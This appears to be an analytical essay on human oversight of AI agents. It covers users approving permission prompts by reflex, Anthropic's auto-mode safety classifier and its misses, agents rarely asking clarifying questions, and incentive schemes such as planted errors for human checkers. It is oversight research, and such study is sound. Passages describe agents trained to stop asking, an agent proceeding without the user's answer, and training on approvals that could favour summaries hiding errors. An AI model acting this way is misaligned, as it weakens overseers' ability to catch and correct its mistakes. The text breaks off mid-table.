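Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would do the same if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users fail to read the prompts. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

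Part of the difference between reading a plan and reading a command is that a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Reading one plan can therefore let the user steer a whole series of actions on a matter where she has views of her own, while reading one command affects a single action on a matter she has mostly left to the agent.

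Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed anything that runs through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

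This can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a user needs 10 seconds to read a command properly, and one command in 5,000 would do harm. She would spend about 14 hours reading for each harmful command she came across, so reading pays only if the harm would cost her more than 14 hours of work. (The numbers are invented, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often a prompt concerns a dangerous command.)

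### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command when it appears. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

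The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped. (The 137 and the 110 follow from the published totals.)

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only what auto mode let through, they would have caught 6 of the remaining 116 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

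Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the general problem approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A break would help if testers were tired, but not if they had learned from experience that the prompts were harmless, which may also explain the decline. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are could reasonably put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 7 after five harmless prompts and at 1 in 52 after fifty.

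The study is probably better evidence of the decline than of the level. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command, whereas real users could lose files. In the Oversight Game, the testers' *B*<sub>H</sub> was close to zero. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have clicked faster. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

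Anthropic's comparison of real sessions suggests the same conclusion but has different weaknesses. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

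In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. Willison also notes that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and calls for more independent evidence that the system can withstand attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

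### Interrupting instead of approving

A user who approves everything automatically may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. A typical session has about four turns, so the chance of at least one interruption per session rises from about 19 to 31 percent, if interruptions are independent.

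Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and intervening. Its data fit that reading, but users don't always interrupt because they have checked the work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without examining the work. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more intervention however closely the user watches.

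When companies built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and only 11 percent of stops were to ask for approval before acting. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that the model may not be stopping at the right moments.

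In early 2026, an experienced user of Claude Code approved the agent's actions without reading them but sometimes stepped in, and the agent asked more often when the work was harder. Their behavior therefore did not fit the description of mutual neglect.

### Checks that miss the error

Even users who make an effort may miss what is wrong with an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic tests on two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect on the other two. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the automatic tests covered only basic functions.

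The table follows the 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect.

| Step | Attempts that got this far |
|---|---|
| **Did some checking beyond the required tests** | 65 |
| **Checked something specific to the task** | 40 |
| **Produced evidence of the defect** | 35 |
| **Recognised the defect** | 30 |
| **Fixed it** | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 percent. They commonly failed by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own code. Neither would reveal the refund error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 79 percent of the failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

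Unlike the overseers in the formal models, the participants usually spent effort on checks that prevented nothing, without knowing it. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the results depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

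### How often agents ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how often coding agents ask for missing information. They took 500 real software problems with full descriptions and used a language model to remove much of the detail. The agent could question a second model, which played the user and had the full description. Agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned doing so. The researchers then tried three increasingly strong instructions about asking. The table gives the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent still did not ask.

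| Model | "You may ask" | "Make sure everything is clear" | "Asking is critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 44% | 42% | 18% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| **Claude Haiku 3.5** | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| **DeepSeek-V2** | 31% | 83% | 94% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 57% | 9% | 6% |
| **Qwen 3 Coder** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column headings paraphrase the instructions. Llama's low figures are misleading because under the two stronger instructions it also asked about more than 90 percent of the tasks that were already complete.

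When the researchers required the models to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the tasks with incomplete descriptions, up to 74 percent more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full descriptions. Even Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when it had a choice, was able to ask useful questions. It asked about six per task and benefited from the answers.

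Newer models still rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent.

The agents also asked mostly about the wrong things. Of 609 questions, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. When a question on an information task did address a missing requirement, the agent then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. In one failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024.

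Coding agents do not always do better by asking more questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 software tasks with missing information, found that performance often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows, while the burden on the user increases. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models obtained about as much information from roughly four questions as Qwen did from six, because they searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there.

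### Why agents learn not to ask

Developers usually train coding agents on tasks that a program can score, such as making a set of tests pass. If nobody answers questions during training, asking one only uses up a step. The agent is then in the same position as one whose supervisor always trusts it, and training will make it ask less often. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suspect that training methods cause Qwen's silence, and they call for methods that reward more than finishing the task.

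Training can also raise the ask rate. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification, which it did for 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in about 84 percent of cases. Some methods with similar ask rates were considerably less accurate, so the ask rate alone is a poor target for developers.

Instructions given after training also have a large effect on how often agents ask. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked the user questions, mostly to get confirmation, in 78 percent of cases when she wanted to review first and in 16 percent when she told them to act. Claude Code's settings have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although the agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly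 rely on its doing so. Another mode, meant for automated runs, disables the question tool.

For a time, Claude Code also carried on if users didn't answer its questions quickly. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer's account from July, describes how the agent offered a choice of approaches, got no reply within 60 seconds and picked one itself. Anthropic later made this behaviour optional and off by default. Tsukuboshi, in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that some users want it because they leave the agent with a long job and come back to find that it stopped at a question soon after they left.

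### From constant prompts to few questions

When a user of Claude Code in Manual mode approves by reflex, the agent asks very often and the user barely checks. This differs from mutual neglect, in which the agent also rarely asks. It is also unstable, because an agent gains by no longer asking a human who always trusts it, as in the Oversight Game. Claude's model cannot stop asking on its own, because fixed rules generate the prompts, but the user can write an allow-rule and the developer can change the default.

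Users wrote broad rules or bypassed the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. One reason it gave was the 97 percent approval rate. It has since extended the default to interactive sessions on all plans. Each step was a sensible response to the one before. If nobody reads the prompts, removing them saves time and loses little protection.

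When agents stop asking useless questions, they may stop asking useful ones too. A user who no longer has to approve commands can start a long job and turn to something else. Any clarifying question then waits until she returns, and the delay makes it seem not worth asking. If the developer responds by telling the agent to keep going, or by training it on sessions in which questions mainly caused delay, the agent will ask less. The user then has fewer reasons to come back before the job is done. The pair has moved from frequent asking and little checking to little of either, without anyone deciding that the agent should stop asking about what it doesn't understand.

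### What an automated checker changes

In auto mode, a classifier checks some of the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing files within the project normally go ahead without review. The classifier examines most other actions, including most shell commands, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The program goes back to prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, uses a similar system. Its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats in that mode interrupt the user at least once.

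The classifier makes reading commands much less valuable to the user. In the tester study, people who read every prompt stopped 143 dangerous commands without the classifier's help, but would have stopped only 6 that the classifier missed. The benefit of reading fell by a factor of about 24, while the effort per command stayed the same. If reading was barely worthwhile before, the user has no reason to continue. She may also read less closely just because something else is checking, as people do when they share a task with a second checker. For commands like those in the study, reading little is now closer to efficient delegation than to neglect.

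But Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who already review each action carefully. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The classifier also changes the agent's incentives. A reflexive user approves a dangerous command as readily as a safe one, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the safe one. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent wastes a step, so an agent trained with the classifier running has a reason to avoid dangerous commands from the start. The classifier keeps checking at the same rate over time, even when the agent behaves well, much like the inspector in the inspection game who can commit to a rate of checking.

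The classifier has much less effect on whether the agent asks what the user wants. It is designed to stop harmful actions, and a program that ignores refunds is not harmful in that sense. Writing such a program is an ordinary edit within the project, which the classifier would not normally review. Only a clarifying question or a careful reading of the code would reveal the mistake, and auto mode discourages the question. Even among dangerous actions, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user could have corrected this in a few seconds if the agent had asked.

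### The three tests

A user who alone began checking every permission prompt would probably lose by it, because reading every command takes hours and seldom turns up anything, especially with a classifier in place. Whether an agent would lose by asking more clarifying questions depends on whether the user is there to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that an agent whose user replies promptly does better if it asks about missing information, and users who reject 39 percent of plans are clearly reading some of what the agent shows them. Staying silent with such a user is not a best response. It is a habit from training that no longer fits the situation, and better training could correct it without any change by the user.

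Coding agents and their users come closest to a stable pattern of rarely asking and rarely checking when the user leaves the agent to work alone, because neither side then gains much by changing alone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. If she has a one-half chance of being available in each period, an agent with no competition for her attention waits two periods on average for an answer. If the chance is one tenth, it waits ten. The agents in the model cannot guess, but a real agent can, and guessing becomes more attractive as the wait grows. If the agent never asks, a user who checks in more often finds no questions waiting and has to search the work for problems herself.

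Part of a better arrangement that would also be stable already exists. The user reads plans and answers a few questions about what she wants, and the classifier handles routine commands. Agents can also ask without stopping. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies what agents do when information is missing: some ask and wait, some ask while they carry on, and some proceed on an assumption, with or without pointing it out. When an agent points out an assumption, the user's later check is much easier because she knows where to look.

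Wang and colleagues show that timing also matters. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the user can reply while it keeps working, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In their simulations, a policy that coordinated the agents' questions reduced total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. But a central controller makes every decision in that model, including which question the human answers. The result is evidence that a better arrangement exists, but it doesn't show that a developer and a busy user would each keep to it.

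A missed error may also harm someone else, such as a customer whose refund disappears. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that developers and employers often leave users formally responsible for an agent's mistakes without the time, knowledge or authority to prevent them. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share that responsibility. In the models' terms, this would change the payoffs of the players who set the defaults.

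Agents, and the companies that make them, clearly respond to users, but it is less clear whether users check less when agents ask less. Agents asked far less when told to act, Anthropic removed prompts that people were not reading, and for a while Claude Code stopped waiting for people who did not answer. None of these studies reduced an agent's questions and then measured whether users checked its work less closely. Anthropic's testers became less careful after *more* prompts, and its experienced users interrupted more often when they no longer approved each step, so fewer prompts may even free some attention for better checks.

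Users do respond to visible failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had failed the tests on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if success does restore trust that quickly, users will do little to check an agent that guesses instead of asking, as long as its wrong guesses pass the tests.

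## Paying people to watch an AI that is nearly always right

Users of coding agents mostly check work they requested themselves. Other people are paid to check an AI's output, for example by correcting its data labels or reviewing its advice on job applicants. Their employer sees the answers they submit but usually not how carefully they checked, and if the AI is nearly always right, careless checkers submit almost the same answers as careful ones. In the studies below, only the human makes choices, because the AI errs at a fixed rate and cannot choose to ask for help.

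### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

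One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or almost all of the time, and were told the figure in their instructions. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the other 32 counted.

| | Seconds per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 20 | – | 72% |
| **75% AI** | 30 | 53% | 75% |
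| **85% AI** | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| **Near-perfect AI** | 19 | 85% | 85% |

(The times and accuracies for the AI groups are the averages without AI plus the estimated differences.)

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI clearly spent more time than those with the 85 percent AI. Their decisions were only one percentage point more accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, they scored about 0.2 points higher, which is on the border of statistical significance. Only the difference in time fits the description of the results as "clear and striking" in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*

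Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the title also suggests that a good AI made people put in less effort than they would have without it. The weaker AI made people work harder than usual.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85 percent AI would have done better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74 percent. We can estimate from the table that, for every 100 applications, the recruiters corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors but overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. With the 75 percent AI, they corrected about 24 of 25 errors and overruled about 23 correct recommendations. Correcting 24 of 25 errors seems too good for people who got 72 percent right unaided, so these estimates are rough. More attention would have helped the recruiters with the 85 percent AI only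 if it had also made them better at judging when to disagree.

Professional fact-checkers had a similar problem in an experiment described by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they gave its score too little weight.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. They described one AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some", so we can't tell which difference affected the recruiters. Collins expects a repeat experiment to reproduce the result on time and effort, but not the result on accuracy.

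### When a better AI leads to more errors

Dell'Acqua's model explains why accuracy could fall in principle. A recruiter sees the AI's assessment of a candidate and either follows it or investigates, which takes effort but always reveals whether the candidate is good. Suppose she would give up at most a tenth of the value of a correct decision to avoid that effort. She then investigates only if she is between 10 and 90 percent sure that the candidate is good after seeing the assessment. With a better AI, she is in that range less often.

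| AI's accuracy alone | Decisions left to the AI | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

(These figures apply Dell'Acqua's formulas to a pool in which half the candidates are good. The paper itself gives no numerical example.)

The recruiter makes more errors with the middle AI than with the worst one, because she trusts it with many more decisions. But she also investigates only about half as many candidates. Counting both errors and effort, her average loss per decision falls from 0.090 with the worst AI to 0.056 with the middle one. The better AI is therefore worse only for someone who is affected by the errors but not by the effort, as an employer who pays by the hour can be.

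### The price of attention

An employer could try to keep people vigilant by paying them for accuracy. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational employer may therefore delay adopting a good AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or use the AI alone and accept occasional failures, even when a human and an AI together would give the best results.

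Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a checker who makes effort *e* notices an error with a probability that rises with *e*. In the simplest case, that probability is *e* itself, the effort costs her *e*²/2, and the output is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *e*).

If she earns *R* for each correct output, her expected payoff is *R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2. Extra effort raises her expected pay at the rate *pR* and her cost at the rate *e*, so she chooses *e* = *pR*. To keep her effort at 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, the employer has to pay the following.

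| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 5 |

Her effort costs her only 0.125 per output in every row. In the last row, the employer pays her 500 for nearly every output, and almost all of that pay is for outputs the AI got right without her.

Yin and colleagues show that if the reward rises in a straight line with accuracy, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Checking a random sample of outputs doesn't help, because the sample will contain few errors too. Under more complicated rules, such as a bonus for exceeding a target, pay for a checker who does not mind risk must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. That growth is far slower, but it has no upper limit.

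Their proof requires one pay schedule to work at every error rate, but an employer who knows the error rate can do better. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a bonus of 824 for each error-free batch of 1,000 outputs would also produce an effort of 0.5, and would cost the employer an average of only about 0.50 per output. (This example is not in the paper.) But the employer would have to find out about every error in the batch, either by paying someone else to check or by waiting for the errors to do harm. Fines would also work in theory, but Yin and colleagues assume that pay is never negative. A fine of 500 per error would be 4,000 times the amount needed to compensate the checker for her effort on one output, and few people would take the job.

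### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks instead. The employer secretly replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a fixed share of items and pays the checker a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5 percent of items are sentinels and the bonus is 10, her expected pay rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per unit of effort. She therefore chooses an effort of 0.5, however rarely the AI makes a mistake. Since she can't tell which items are sentinels, she makes the same effort on all of them.

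In a batch of 1,000 items, she corrects about 25 of the 50 sentinels and earns 250 in bonuses. The employer's cost no longer depends on the AI's error rate, but the benefit still does. At an error rate of 10 percent, the other 950 items contain 95 real errors, and she catches about 48, so the bonuses cost about 5 per real error caught. At 0.1 percent, she catches roughly one real error in every two batches, at a cost of about 526 each. If a missed error does less damage than that, the employer does better to skip the bonuses and accept the AI's occasional mistakes, which would be efficient delegation. Like an announced inspection rate, the scheme also works only if the employer keeps it up when the checker rarely finds a real error.

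A checker who recognises sentinels can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues prefer to use real mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected, because these look like any other output. Invented errors are easier to produce in quantity but easier to recognise as sentinels. A checker who can only partly tell sentinels from ordinary items still has some incentive to check the ordinary ones, but a weaker one. If an ordinary item seems only 1 percent likely to be a sentinel, the checker's effort on it falls to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

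Yin and colleagues used the scheme to collect labels for statistical estimates. It cost about 80 percent less than standard methods to estimate opinions from an election survey with the same precision, and about 70 percent less for data on proteins. But the people checking the labels were simulated and followed the effort formula. Sentinels still did better when these simulated checkers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the formula predicts. The experiments show what sentinels could save if people respond to bonuses roughly as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people respond that way.

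Planting errors has other drawbacks. Someone has to prepare the errors and know the right answers, and the employer has to remove any the checker misses before they do harm. In data labelling, this means discarding an item. For an agent that moves money or deletes files, software has to block the planted action even after the supervisor approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planted errors to notice when an overseer needs a break or retraining. But they warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to evaluate staff.

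It matters that the bonus is for finding errors and not just for working without the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 180 people classify distorted photographs within a time limit. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen the label themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI was unsure.

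| | Accepted the AI's label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 50% | 64.3% |
| **Bonus on every photograph** | 13% | 63.2% |
| **Bonus where the AI was unsure** | 20% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but hardly changed accuracy. Many people in the second group chose to classify a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's label, at a rate of 45 percent compared with 17 percent without a bonus. Some of them may have looked and agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money. The third group's accuracy rose most, from 50 to 57 percent, on photographs that people generally classify better than the AI.

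### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports already use a form of sentinel task. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn straight away whether they caught the planted item, whereas real weapons are too rare to provide much feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few planted items must retrain and pass a test before screening again. So the main incentive is the threat of retraining, not a bonus.

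At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of planted items. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 percent looked fake because they had either a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 percent for items projected into bags.

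Even if screeners had caught every one of those suspicious-looking items because it looked fake, they would still have caught about 82 percent of the others (88 − 34 = 54, out of 66). The raters had also spent an hour learning what flaws to look for and worked without time pressure, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would have at work. Real screeners therefore seem to search properly under this system, although the study doesn't show how well they would search without it.

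Planted items may also help by making threats less rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggested that they had pressed "no target" too quickly out of habit. Wolfe's group then used harder images that resembled baggage X-rays, and people still missed more of the rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The group later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners too.

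*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that it contains no target. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they not only see less but also demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. *XRIndex*, a study of a test for selecting screeners, notes that rarity does not seem to change people's ability to tell threats from harmless objects.

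Demanding more evidence can be sensible when targets are rare. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If half the bags contain a target, the screener should report one whenever the evidence favours one. If only 2 percent do, the evidence has to favour a target by more than 49 to 1. But at an airport, a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, so screeners should demand much less evidence than that.

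### Other reasons people stop checking

People might check little for reasons other than poorly designed pay. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. Somebody who watches several instruments should look less often at the reliable ones, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. An operator who misses a fault was complacent only if they looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

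In Yin and colleagues' simple example, a person who bears the whole loss *H* from a missed error chooses an effort of *pH*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong. If *H* is 50, her effort is 0.5 when the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time and 0.05 when it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. At an effort of 0.05 she misses 95 percent of the errors, but checking more would not be worth the extra effort.

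People may also be unable to stay attentive even when it would be worthwhile. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, observers watched a moving pointer for rare double jumps and missed more of them after the first half-hour. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

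Lastly, people may lose the skill they need to check an AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", since people who only approve an AI's work get less practice at doing it themselves. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and proposes regular work without AI as one remedy.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates how much of such work people would need to keep their skill, assuming they learn only from the AI's failures and forget when they are not involved. The share of cases they must work on is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, the share is 50 percent at a failure rate of 10 percent, 91 percent at 1 percent and 99 percent at 0.1 percent.

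But this depends heavily on assuming that people learn nothing from checking correct answers. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the required share is about 15 percent when the AI fails 10 percent of the time and 17 percent when it fails 0.1 percent of the time. That increase is too small to matter much.

Loss of skill can also weaken the incentive to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, show that rational workers who differ only slightly in their ability to verify an AI's output can behave very differently. A person who slowly gets worse at finding errors might therefore keep checking for a long time and then suddenly stop.

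The explanations predict different remedies.

| Reason for little checking | What should improve it |
|---|---|
| **Weak pay for accuracy** | A larger bonus for each error found |
| **Sensible sampling** | Costlier errors, or news that the AI has become less reliable |
| **Limits of vigilance** | A rest, or fewer competing tasks |
| **Loss of skill** | Practice without the AI |

An experiment could vary these separately while using the same AI and the same hidden errors. It could also show the faulty item to people who missed the error and ask them what is wrong with it. Those who then find it still have the skill and probably did not look closely the first time, while those who still can't find it need training. To test for sensible sampling, researchers would also have to work out how much checking was worthwhile, which few studies do.

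The existing experiments give only partial answers. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than recruiters without AI in the first half of the scored task, and about 8 seconds longer in the second half. Such a large difference from the start suggests that the recruiters with the 75 percent AI were responding to what they knew about it, not that the other groups had become tired. Participants in the study by Holstein and colleagues clearly responded to pay. Neither study lasted long enough to reveal a loss of skill. The results from Anthropic's 1,053 testers don't separate fatigue from sensible sampling.

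### When only the human responds

This kind of neglect can be stable, because a checker whose pay depends only on accuracy would be worse off if they alone made more effort. If errors are harmful enough, there is also a better arrangement, in which the employer plants errors and the checker looks for them. The neglect is not mutual, though, because the AI makes the same number of mistakes whether or not anyone is watching.

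Checking can cost much less if the AI marks its doubtful answers. Suppose an AI that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time marks 1 percent of its outputs, and these contain 90 percent of its errors. The error rate among the marked outputs is then 9 percent. To get an effort of 0.5 on these, the employer has to pay about 5.6 for each correct output instead of 500, and pays it on only one output in a hundred. The Wharton summary similarly says that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. An agent that stops asking therefore makes checking much more expensive, which is one half of the mutual dependence that a neglect equilibrium needs.

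For the neglect to be mutual, the AI would also have to respond to the checker. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen if developers count approvals as success when they train an AI. Tired overseers approve confident, simple summaries more readily than careful ones, so training on their approvals would favour such summaries, which would make errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured whether it occurs.

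## Two checkers who rely on each other: nurses and teams of AI agents

An employer who doubts that one person will stay attentive can add another. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them, and some developers have AI agents review each other's work. If two checkers each catch 90 percent of errors and work independently, together they miss only 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 60 percent, the pair misses 40 percent of 40 percent, or 16 percent, which is more than the 10 percent one careful checker would miss.

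### Why a partner makes care worth less

When either checker can stop an error, one checker's care matters only for the errors the other would miss. The table shows how many more errors per 100 the pair stops when one checker is careful (catching 90 percent) instead of casual (catching 60 percent).

| Her partner | Missed if she is casual | Missed if she is careful | Errors her care stops |
|---|---|---|---|
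| **None** | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| **Casual** | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| **Careful** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Economists call efforts like these substitutes, because more of one makes the other less valuable. In a stag hunt, efforts are complements, because hunting stag succeeds only if the other hunter does it too. Asking and overseeing are also complements in the Oversight Game, where a correction requires both. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the total effort, the lowest effort or the highest effort. A pair of checkers is closest to the highest-effort case, because one good checker is nearly enough.

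This changes which outcomes are stable. Suppose both checkers mind every missed error equally, whoever missed it, and that the effort of being careful is expressed as an equivalent number of missed errors per 100.

| Cost of care to each checker | Stable outcome | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 3** | Both careful | 1% |
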